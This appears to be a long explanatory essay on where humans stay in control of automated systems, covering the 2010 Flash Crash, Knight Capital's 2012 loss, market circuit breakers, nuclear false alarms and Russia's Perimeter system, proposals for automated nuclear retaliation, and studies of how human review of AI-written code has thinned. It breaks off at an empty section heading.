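Markets were already nervous on 6 May because of the debt crisis in Greece. At 14:32 New York time, an American mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of the shares it held. The E-mini, which follows the S&P 500 index, is the Chicago futures contract that trading firms had been racing to exploit. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructs what happened next.

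The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". It had sold as many contracts in one day once in the preceding year, when it combined orders entered by hand with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that day, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

At its 9% setting, the program would have sold much more slowly in a normal market. Over the three previous days, the E-mini traded about 2.4 million contracts per 405-minute session, or 5,900 a minute. At 9% of that rate, the program would have needed about two hours and 20 minutes to finish. It actually sold 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, which implies that volume was around five times normal.

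The setting was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant the market could absorb more selling. But much of the trading consisted of high-frequency traders passing contracts to one another. In one 14-second stretch, according to the joint report, they bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings. Each of those trades raised the volume and allowed the program to sell faster.

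People had decided to sell and chosen the 9% rule, but nobody approved the individual orders. The program kept selling until about 14:51, and nobody at the company seems to have stopped it while prices were collapsing.

### The buyers withdraw

By 14:45:28 traders were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The E-mini had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes. The Chicago exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds.

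The exchange had designed this pause to prevent one set of automatic sales from triggering the next. Many investors leave "stop" orders, which become sell orders once the price falls to a chosen level. If the exchange's computer calculates that executing these orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, it stops matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still place and cancel orders during the pause, and trading resumes with an auction. The CFTC told Congress that the same mechanism had also paused two currency futures that day.

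Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon rose. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out why a market is falling, so the pause probably helped by letting buy orders, mostly from computers, accumulate before the next trade. The recovery could have followed the pause by coincidence, but the fund's program sold its other 40,000 contracts after the pause, more than it had sold before, while the price went up. This suggests that the return of buyers mattered more than the end of the selling.

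Individual stocks had no such pause across all exchanges, and many kept falling after 14:45. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was almost 1,000 points (about 9%) below the previous day's close. It ended the day down 348 points.

People had more influence on this second stage. Many firms that normally offered to buy and sell shares had set their computers to stop trading after an unusual price move so that staff could assess the risk. According to the joint report, some firms resumed at worse prices and a significant number withdrew. Others traded by hand but could follow only some of their stocks, because volume had risen almost tenfold. Returning decisions to people therefore reduced buying when it was most needed.

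With few real offers to buy left, some sell orders matched with "stub quotes", token prices that dealers posted to meet a duty to quote and never expected to trade at. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a cent. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

### What part did high-frequency traders play?

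In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined E-mini trades from 3 to 6 May 2010, using records that linked each trade to an account. Among more than 15,000 accounts, they identified a group that bought and sold constantly while holding small positions. They classified the 16 that traded most often as high-frequency traders and the rest of the group as market makers.

The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts. While the price was falling, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Intermediaries could not have absorbed that excess without changing how they traded. Other traders bought most of it, often while selling shares, which spread the fall from the Chicago futures market to the stock market.

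The researchers also measured, second by second, how each group's holdings changed as prices moved. They found no significant difference between the high-frequency traders' pattern during the 13 minutes of falling prices and their pattern in ordinary trading, while the market makers' pattern did change. A test on 13 minutes of data could miss a modest change, but the result is evidence against the idea that the fastest firms suddenly behaved differently.

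High-frequency traders' usual behaviour could still do harm. Shortly before the trading pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. They also tended to take the last contracts on offer before a price moved, which left slower traders to deal at the new price. On the three days before the crash, they made 34% of all purchases that accepted an existing offer, but 58% of those made just before the price rose.

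Kirilenko and colleagues changed their emphasis over the years. In 2011 they wrote that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse by their response to the selling. In 2014 they wrote that these traders had contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others. In the abstract of the version that the Journal of Finance accepted in 2016, they reported only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change during the crash. All three can be true, since a trading pattern that does little damage on an ordinary day can deepen a crash.

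The study and the joint report don't independently confirm each other, because the regulators based part of their account on the study's first draft. Menkveld and Yueshen stress a different cause, arguing that the usual trading between the E-mini and the SPY fund may have broken down. They also found that about half of the orders from the fund company's program were market orders, which accept existing offers to buy. This contradicts the data firm Nanex's claim that the program only waited for buyers to come to it.

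In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with trying to push prices down by placing large E-mini orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. The authorities said he had contributed to the shortage of buyers on 6 May 2010, but he had switched off his main program before the steepest part of the fall, so he is unlikely to have caused the crash alone. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, had concluded in 2010 that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

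Regulators needed far longer to understand the crash than it took to happen. The SEC began collecting order records from the exchanges in June to test whether buyers had disappeared from the stock market first, but it did not have the records in a single database until mid-August. In 2012 it ordered the exchanges to build a central record of orders and trades.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how Knight prepared for a new NYSE scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new code for SMARS, a system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges.

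The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003, and it reused Power Peg's software switch. Power Peg had once counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the system and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July a technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a colleague to check the work, and nobody did. On the missed server, the switch for the new scheme would start the old function, whose stopping check no longer worked.

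At about 08:01 on 1 August, an internal system began sending e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 to a group of staff before the market opened at 09:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. The firm had almost 90 minutes to find the fault before it could lose money.

Power Peg handled 212 customer orders that Knight had received before the market opened. After the opening, it kept sending new orders for each one, no matter how many shares it had already traded. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some stocks and owed $3.15 billion of shares in others.

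Senior staff noticed almost immediately that large positions were building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer. But the firm's main risk monitor gave no automatic warnings, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the system that sent the orders.

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic stop at the account's limit would have acted within about a second, whereas a person taking 15 seconds to decide would have let through another $37 million in positions. Knight's staff could stop SMARS but had no instructions on when to disconnect it, so they searched for the fault while SMARS was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which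 then began running Power Peg too.

Having people approve the customers' orders would not have helped, because the 212 orders were genuine. Having them approve the orders that SMARS sent to the exchanges might have, since a clerk would probably have questioned an order after seeing it repeated a few times. But a firm that handled a tenth of the market could not have employed enough clerks to do this every day. An automatic check comparing the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it would have caught the error, but Knight did not have one.

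The loss nearly bankrupted Knight. Outside investors rescued it within days, and it merged with a rival, Getco, in July 2013. That October it agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under its market access rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss was probably the stronger warning to other firms.

### From circuit breakers to kill switches

The market access rule already applied when Knight failed. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and it took effect from July 2011. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if its price or size looks wrong, it appears to duplicate another order, or it would take the firm or a customer past a preset financial limit. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate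 that referred only to "processes" for complying, without noticing that this differed from the certification the rule required.

Knight had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether others could send mistaken orders. Regulators could penalise Knight under the rule for inadequate controls, but the rule could not ensure that anyone had connected the $2 million limit.

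Exchanges apply other controls. The SEC told Congress that within two weeks of the Flash Crash, the exchanges had proposed a five-minute pause across all markets for any S&P 500 stock that moved more than 10% in five minutes. The SEC (2010) approved the plan in June without waiting the usual 30 days after publishing it.

Such a pause begins after a bad trade. From April 2013 the exchanges replaced it with price bands, known as "limit up-limit down", which prevent the trade. A computer sets the band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If a stock has averaged $100, nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

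Regulators also changed the circuit breakers that stop trading across the whole stock market. Under the old rules, the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, and a fall of that size did not stop trading after 14:30, so the breakers could not have helped on 6 May 2010. Under the rules in force since 2013, a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 before 15:25 stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

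After Knight, American exchanges began offering kill switches, which cancel all of a firm's waiting orders and block new ones when the firm passes a limit it has chosen. Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, requires exchanges and other important market operators to test their technology, keep backups and report failures. It does not cover brokers like Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

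| Control | What people decide | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| Market access limits | The limits for each firm and customer | Rejects orders that break them |
| Price bands | The width of the band | Blocks trades outside it and pauses the stock |
| Market-wide circuit breakers | The size of fall that counts | Stops all trading in shares |
| Exchange kill switch | A firm's limit, or when to press the switch | Cancels the firm's orders and blocks new ones |
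| Regulation SCI | How to test and repair systems | Varies by system |

None of these controls requires a person to approve a trade. Unlike a warship's preset conditions for automatic fire, these limits stop the machine from acting.

European Union rules that took effect in 2018 go further. Firms must watch their trading programs as they run and receive alerts within five seconds of a problem. A program that repeats a strategy too many times must shut down until a designated employee turns it back on. A named person must authorise any order that the firm still wants to send after a limit has blocked it, but ordinary trades go ahead without human approval.

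### The CFTC's abandoned rule

The response was more limited in the futures market, where the Flash Crash began. In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have required some firms that traded futures by computer to register. Firms, brokers and exchanges would all have had to apply limits to orders before they reached the market. Firms would also have had to test their programs, be able to shut them down, and have qualified staff monitor them during trading.

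Those duties would have put a human on the loop. Even this proposal did not require anyone to approve orders.

Trading firms objected most to a clause that would have let the CFTC and the Justice Department inspect their source code without a subpoena. They said the code was their most valuable secret and that the government might not keep it safe. In 2016 the CFTC narrowed the proposal so that its commissioners would have to authorise requests for code, but the opposition continued.

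The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020 and adopted a set of risk principles that December. These require exchanges to have rules for preventing and managing disruptions from electronic trading, to apply limits before orders execute, and to report serious disruptions. The CFTC argued that exchanges and firms had already introduced many of the controls it had wanted in 2015. Critics within the commission thought the principles left too much to the exchanges, but neither side defended human approval.

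### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. He typed the figure into the field for the number of units instead of the one for the value, and created an order worth $444 billion. The two British regulators that investigated, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, published their findings in May 2024.

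Citigroup's system showed the trader a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. He could dismiss them all at once, and he did. This was a clear case of nominal approval, since he confirmed the order without reading what he was approving.

Other limits in the system, which could not be overridden, blocked $255 billion of the basket. The remaining $189 billion went to a program that would sell it gradually over the day. The program had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader noticed and cancelled the rest. Share prices fell sharply for a few minutes in several countries, most of all in Sweden.

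Automatic blocks stopped 57% of the mistaken order, and the warnings stopped none of it. The trader cancelled nearly all of the rest in time, but only because the program was selling slowly. If it had traded as fast as Knight's, he would have been too late. The regulators criticised Citigroup because it had no block that would have rejected the whole basket and its staff were slow to respond to alerts. They fined it £61.6 million in total, on top of the roughly $48 million it lost on the trades.

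### How the controls performed

Price bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when American shares fell steeply at the opening. The bands paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. They stopped anything from trading at a cent, but many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds and disrupted their pricing. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because traders profit from any gap. With trading in the funds and some of their holdings stopping and starting, traders could not safely trade on the gaps, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. The exchanges later changed how stocks reopened after a pause.

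The market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time. A working group of exchanges and trading firms judged that the breakers had worked as intended, though its members had helped to run the system they were assessing. The S&P 500 still closed 12% down on 16 March, but this does not mean the breakers failed. Investors had good reason to sell, and the breakers exist to give people time to think and find money. A 15-minute halt is long enough for that, unlike a five-second one.

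Automatic limits can also contain the effects of human error, or fail themselves. On 24 January 2023, NYSE staff left a backup system running, and the exchange skipped the opening auctions for more than 250 stocks. Prices jumped, automatic price bands paused trading in dozens of the stocks, and the exchange cancelled thousands of trades. On 3 June 2024, a software fault produced incorrect price bands, and Berkshire Hathaway shares appeared to have fallen 99%. The NYSE halted trading in the shares and cancelled the mistaken trades.

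Price limits respond only to price, regardless of whether the news behind a move is true. On 7 April 2025 the S&P 500 went from a loss of nearly 5% to a gain of more than 3% and back again, after a false report that President Trump was considering a pause in his new tariffs. The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger, because the index never fell 7% and they do not respond to rises.

In November 2025 a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago stopped trading for about ten hours on the exchange that runs the E-mini. In 2015 the exchange had closed most of the pits where people traded futures face to face, so its customers could not go back to trading by hand.

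## Nuclear launch: a human decision kept under extreme time pressure

Trading firms let computers place their orders because a rival could beat them by a few thousandths of a second. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared an attack that could arrive within half an hour, and both considered automating their response. As far as outsiders can tell, both left the decision to launch with people.

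### The president's few minutes

Launch on warning means ordering retaliation when sensors report incoming missiles, before any warhead has exploded. It appeals to a country that keeps missiles in fixed silos, because an attacker knows where they are and could destroy them on the ground. The alternative is to absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, an option to launch while under attack became part of American war plans in the late 1970s. The president is not required to use the option.

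Only the president can order a launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to a Congressional Research Service primer quoted in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. The time available depends on where the attacking missile is launched. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater to the Senate Armed Services Committee, puts the flight time of a land-based Soviet missile at about 30 minutes. A submarine-launched missile takes about 15 minutes.

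Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and ground radars then look for the missile. Using both protects against a fault in either, but radar confirmation comes later because a radar cannot see a distant missile until it rises above the horizon. The main early-warning radars of the 1960s gave about 15 minutes' notice of a land-based missile, so they could confirm an attack only about halfway through its flight.

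| Stage | Land-based missile | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 min | 15 min |
| Radar confirms the satellite warning | 15 min after launch | 5 min after launch |
| Officers reach and brief the president | 2 min | 2 min |
| Crews receive and check the order, then launch | 5 min | 5 min |
| Left for the president to decide | 8 min | 3 min |

The five minutes for the submarine radar, and the times for briefing and launching, are assumptions. The results fit the published estimates. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated three to seven minutes, and War on the Rocks quotes less than 10 minutes.

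People have to assess the warning within the same period. In 1980, duty officers at four command posts first compared their data in a "missile display conference". If the threat still looked possible, they called a "threat assessment conference" with more senior commanders. Only a "missile attack conference" would include the president, and by October 1980 nobody had called one.

The military could take some steps without waiting for the president. Duty officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had instructions to send bomber crews to their aircraft on any sign of attack. The crews could shut the engines down again, and even a bomber in the air can turn back, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

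### What stopped the false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the main American command posts falsely showed a large Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a computer at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. The National Security Archive calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion. By its account, software that simulated an attack for a test somehow reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault.

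The false data stayed on the system for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to be confident that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. If the missiles had come from a nearby submarine, those eight minutes would have used up the president's time to decide. Officers checked with the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. Some officers had doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

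The next serious alarm began at 2:26 in the morning on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported that the count soon jumped to 200 and that SAC crews were starting their engines within two minutes. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's command post also began showing missiles, then 220 that had supposedly landed. Officers called a threat assessment conference, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The alarm lasted about half an hour.

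A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false warning. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip had begun replacing some of the zeros with twos. Hart and Goldwater found that officers distrusted the warning within minutes because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts saw different attacks. On 6 June the fault returned and SAC's crews started their engines again.

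NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack, and SAC told its duty officers to check the sensors before alerting the crews under most conditions. Brown told Carter that the incidents had weakened his confidence in the computers, and he relied on "human safeguards" to prevent anything irreversible. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a harsher assessment by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, blamed poor management and an attempt to make inadequate computers do the job.

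People were not always a calming influence. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates places this in November 1979, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* places it in June 1980, which fits the hour better. Brown's memo does not mention such a call. If Gates had the substance right, the other warning systems, not Brzezinski's judgment, prevented a mistaken recommendation.

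Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, doubted that the safeguards were as strong as Brown claimed. He argued that officers might have gone further if the same faults had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. They did not coincide with a test, but Soviet forces did fire missiles in training between the alarms, in March 1980, and the projected path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that he joined the conference within a minute and that it ended after five minutes, once the missiles had come down in the Soviet Far East.

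### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the Soviet command centre that ran the early-warning satellites. A computer reported one American missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more. The crew found no fault in the equipment but could not see any missiles in the satellite images. Petrov reported the alarm as false. He reasoned that an American attack out of nowhere was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more than a few missiles, and that the satellite system was too new to trust. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

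In the popular account, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, thought that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if their officers had told them an attack was under way and given them only a couple of minutes to decide. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks the danger has been exaggerated. The computer had apparently sent its alarm up the whole chain of command automatically, so Petrov did not keep it from his superiors. Several higher command posts still had to assess it, and Podvig finds no evidence that any of them was ready to accept it.

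Podvig argues mainly from Soviet procedure. The Soviet Union had considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, because its radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough and it expected many of its own missiles to survive an attack. On a credible warning, the leaders would first issue a "preliminary command", which connected the circuits that could carry a launch order. They would then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. The worst likely result of a mistake by Petrov was therefore a preliminary command.

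Podvig's account is more persuasive than the popular one because it explains what would have had to happen next. But he concedes that almost no documents on Soviet accidents are available, so he relies mainly on memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews. We also cannot know how frightened leaders would have behaved.

Other Soviet incidents suggest that officers were used to doubting their machines. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. In January 1978 a commander showing a radar site to a visiting official ran a simulated Chinese attack without telling his superiors. The alarm reached the General Staff, and officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

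### What Perimeter automated

If the Soviet Union waited for explosions before retaliating, a strike could kill its leaders and prevent a response. It developed Perimeter to solve this problem. The system could launch rockets that broadcast the launch order to missile silos, bypassing the commanders in between.

Under Perimeter, the leaders had to issue the preliminary command first. A reserve command post could then order a launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions and had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post. The system is often called the "Dead Hand", in the belief that the order would follow automatically once these conditions held, but Podvig concludes that it never operated that way. He cites Soviet documents showing that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, to be switched on in a crisis after warning the other side. The idea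 did not win enough support among the leaders.

Someone in the reserve post therefore still had to decide, but outsiders do not know how much freedom that officer had. If his orders told him to launch whenever the conditions were met, his approval might have been only nominal. Two men familiar with the system, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said Perimeter also restrained Soviet leaders, because a leader sure of retaliation had less reason to launch early on a doubtful warning. In a more recent interview reported by the blog Russian Defense Policy, Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, said that Perimeter still worked and that Russia had improved it. He did not say who makes the final decision.

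### Should the United States build one?

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both taught nuclear strategy to American officers, proposed an automated nuclear launch system for the United States. In *America Needs a Dead Hand*, they argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were shrinking the time available to decide on a response. A hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target only six minutes after launch, and low-flying stealthy missiles might go undetected until very late. Their proposed AI system would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved beforehand, and order the launch.

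Five years later they described two modes. In manual mode the computer would show the president whichever of his earlier choices best fitted the attack, and in automatic mode it would carry out that choice. They argued that a president who had studied the scenarios in peacetime might choose better than one who had to decide in minutes while rushing to a bunker, especially because presidents do not take part in the military's regular nuclear exercises. As a safeguard, several different algorithms would have to agree, and a person would step in if they did not.

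O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the new weapons changed less than Lowther and McGiffin claimed. A hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over long distances, so it gives leaders more time. Cruise missiles fired at Washington from submarines have been a danger for decades. More importantly, some American missile submarines are always at sea, where a surprise attack is unlikely to find them. O'Brien also doubted that a computer could cope in a war if the enemy was feeding it false data and destroying its sensors.

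He suggested cheaper ways to gain time, such as mobile command posts and in-flight refuelling for the president's aircraft. Lowther and McGiffin had themselves listed a stronger ability to retaliate after an attack as an alternative, but warned that it meant accepting many American deaths in the first strike. But automatic retaliation would not intercept the incoming warheads either, so it could save those lives only by deterring the attack.

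The safeguard could also fail because algorithms that read the same satellite data can make the same mistake, as the two Patriot batteries may have done before Nathan White's death in 2003. A president who chose a response months earlier would have approved it for a scenario, without knowing whether the attack on the screen was real.

### Promises to keep a person in charge

The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning and advice a president receives. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year.

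In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Their statement covered the decision but not the warning systems that inform it, and included no way to verify compliance.

Congress has been cautious. A 2023 bill to bar funding for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control did not pass. The defence authorization act for 2025 only set out a policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two broader bills on human responsibility in military AI, but neither had passed by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

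President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both believed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The position he described covers more than nuclear weapons, but requiring humans to be involved is weaker than requiring them to decide. In its account, China called for keeping AI under human control and mentioned no specific military limits. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

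Russia has moved its published doctrine towards launch on warning. Since 2020 it has reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking it or its allies, and in 2024 it extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the change is partly meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that the underlying procedures have changed little.

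### Why people kept the decision

Submarines probably did the most to make waiting possible. If enough of them survive a first strike, a president who waits too long may lose the missiles in the silos but can still retaliate. The Soviet Union relied on a similar calculation for its mobile land-based missiles. Under the assumptions in one document Podvig cites, only about 15% would survive an attack, but those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Submarines cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the United States had them at sea from 1960 and still built an option to fire its silo missiles before they were hit.

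The consequences of a mistake gave both governments another reason for caution. When Iron Dome fired at machine-gun bullets in 2018, Israel wasted some expensive interceptors. A country that launched nuclear missiles at a false alarm would probably bring a real attack on itself. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences that officers called to evaluate possible threats to North America in the 18 months from January 1979 to June 1980. None of the threats was real. At that rate, about 98 a year, a computer that wrongly confirmed one in 1,000 would start a nuclear war about once a decade. Soviet designers set a much stricter standard for their command system, requiring an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid strike.

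Leaders may also have wanted to keep this power for themselves. Soviet control over nuclear weapons was centralised from the start, and the proposal for an automatic version of Perimeter failed because top leaders did not support it. The documents Podvig describes do not show whether those leaders feared an accident or disliked giving up authority, and either motive would have led them to reject the proposal.

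### Is the president's decision becoming nominal?

An American president has little time, depends on others for information and, if Lowther and McGiffin are right, has never practised the decision. Approval becomes a formality under these conditions. But no missile leaves unless he orders it, so he can refuse by doing nothing, whereas an Aegis crew in Auto-Special has to act to prevent a shot.

The greater danger is in the advice a leader gets. A screen that displays the "closest" of his earlier choices would make that option easier to accept than the others, and officers with only minutes to act would have little reason to argue with it. Better warning systems could add to the problem. Podvig thinks Soviet operators dismissed false alarms partly because they knew their equipment was unreliable. Operators of an AI system that had been right for 20 years would lack the habit of doubt they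 needed when it was wrong.

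## Human review of code written by AI

Many software teams require a second person to read and approve each change before it enters the shared code. A developer may have to approve several changes in one day, whereas an American president may go a whole term without facing a launch decision. AI systems now write much of the code, far faster than colleagues can read it, and pressure on the review rule has grown within about two years.

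### How code review works

A developer who wants to change a shared program usually opens a pull request, a proposal that shows which lines would change. A colleague reads it, perhaps asks for corrections, and approves it. Someone then merges it into the main copy. A team can set its software to refuse any merge without a human colleague's approval, but administrators can exempt some changes or let a program approve them.

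*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) traces code review to the formal inspections that Michael Fagan described at IBM in 1976. Review is now more casual, but developers at large organisations still spend 10–15% of their working hours on it, and feedback often takes more than a day. Reviewers look for bugs, but studies at Microsoft found that they mostly comment on style, small improvements and what the author intended. They also learn how their colleagues' code works.

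A code change is usually still useful tomorrow, so reviewers don't face the kind of deadline that a ship's air defence crew does. The pressure comes from the backlog. If a team can review 100 changes a week but starts proposing 200, after ten weeks it will have 1,000 waiting, which is ten weeks of reviewing. Adding reviewers helps more than it would on a ship, because different people can read different changes at the same time. But the reviewers are mostly the developers themselves, and their managers want them to produce more.

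### A company that asked for twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

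The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

AI may not account for the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

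The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The load grew even more in lines of code, because each developer was changing about 2.4 times as much code.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
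| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| No human review | 11% | 32% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The first three rows are approximate and don't add up to exactly 100% in the second column. The last row overlaps with the others.

For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 after. People commented on roughly 39 of the first 100 and 65 of the later 310, so they did more careful reviewing in total. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. Human decisions eroded because reviewing grew much more slowly than writing. Late in the study, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so some changes went unreviewed because of this new setting, not because a reviewer skipped them.

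Among the changes that people did review, the share they approved without comment rose from about 56% to about 70%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. This looks like a drift towards nominal approval, but a reviewer may read a good change carefully and have nothing to add. The researchers had no data on how long reviewers spent reading.

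AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision, and were no less likely to get a human review. Reviewers therefore do not seem to have neglected AI-written changes in particular.

At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged changes took at least 66 hours from start to finish, and that figure fell in 2026. For changes that a human reviewed with comments, it peaked at about 114 hours and then stayed around 73, above its earlier level of 63. The company reduced delays mainly by letting more changes skip careful review.

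This was one company with generous budgets and many new projects, but there are similar signs elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed identifiably AI-written changes less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, and wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all changes.

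Human reviewers also rely on AI. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. The paper's interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because they have more code to review. The log still records a human approval when the reviewer read only an AI summary, so even the 68% of changes that people reviewed in He's study could overstate how much of the code anyone read.

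### What a flat revert rate can show

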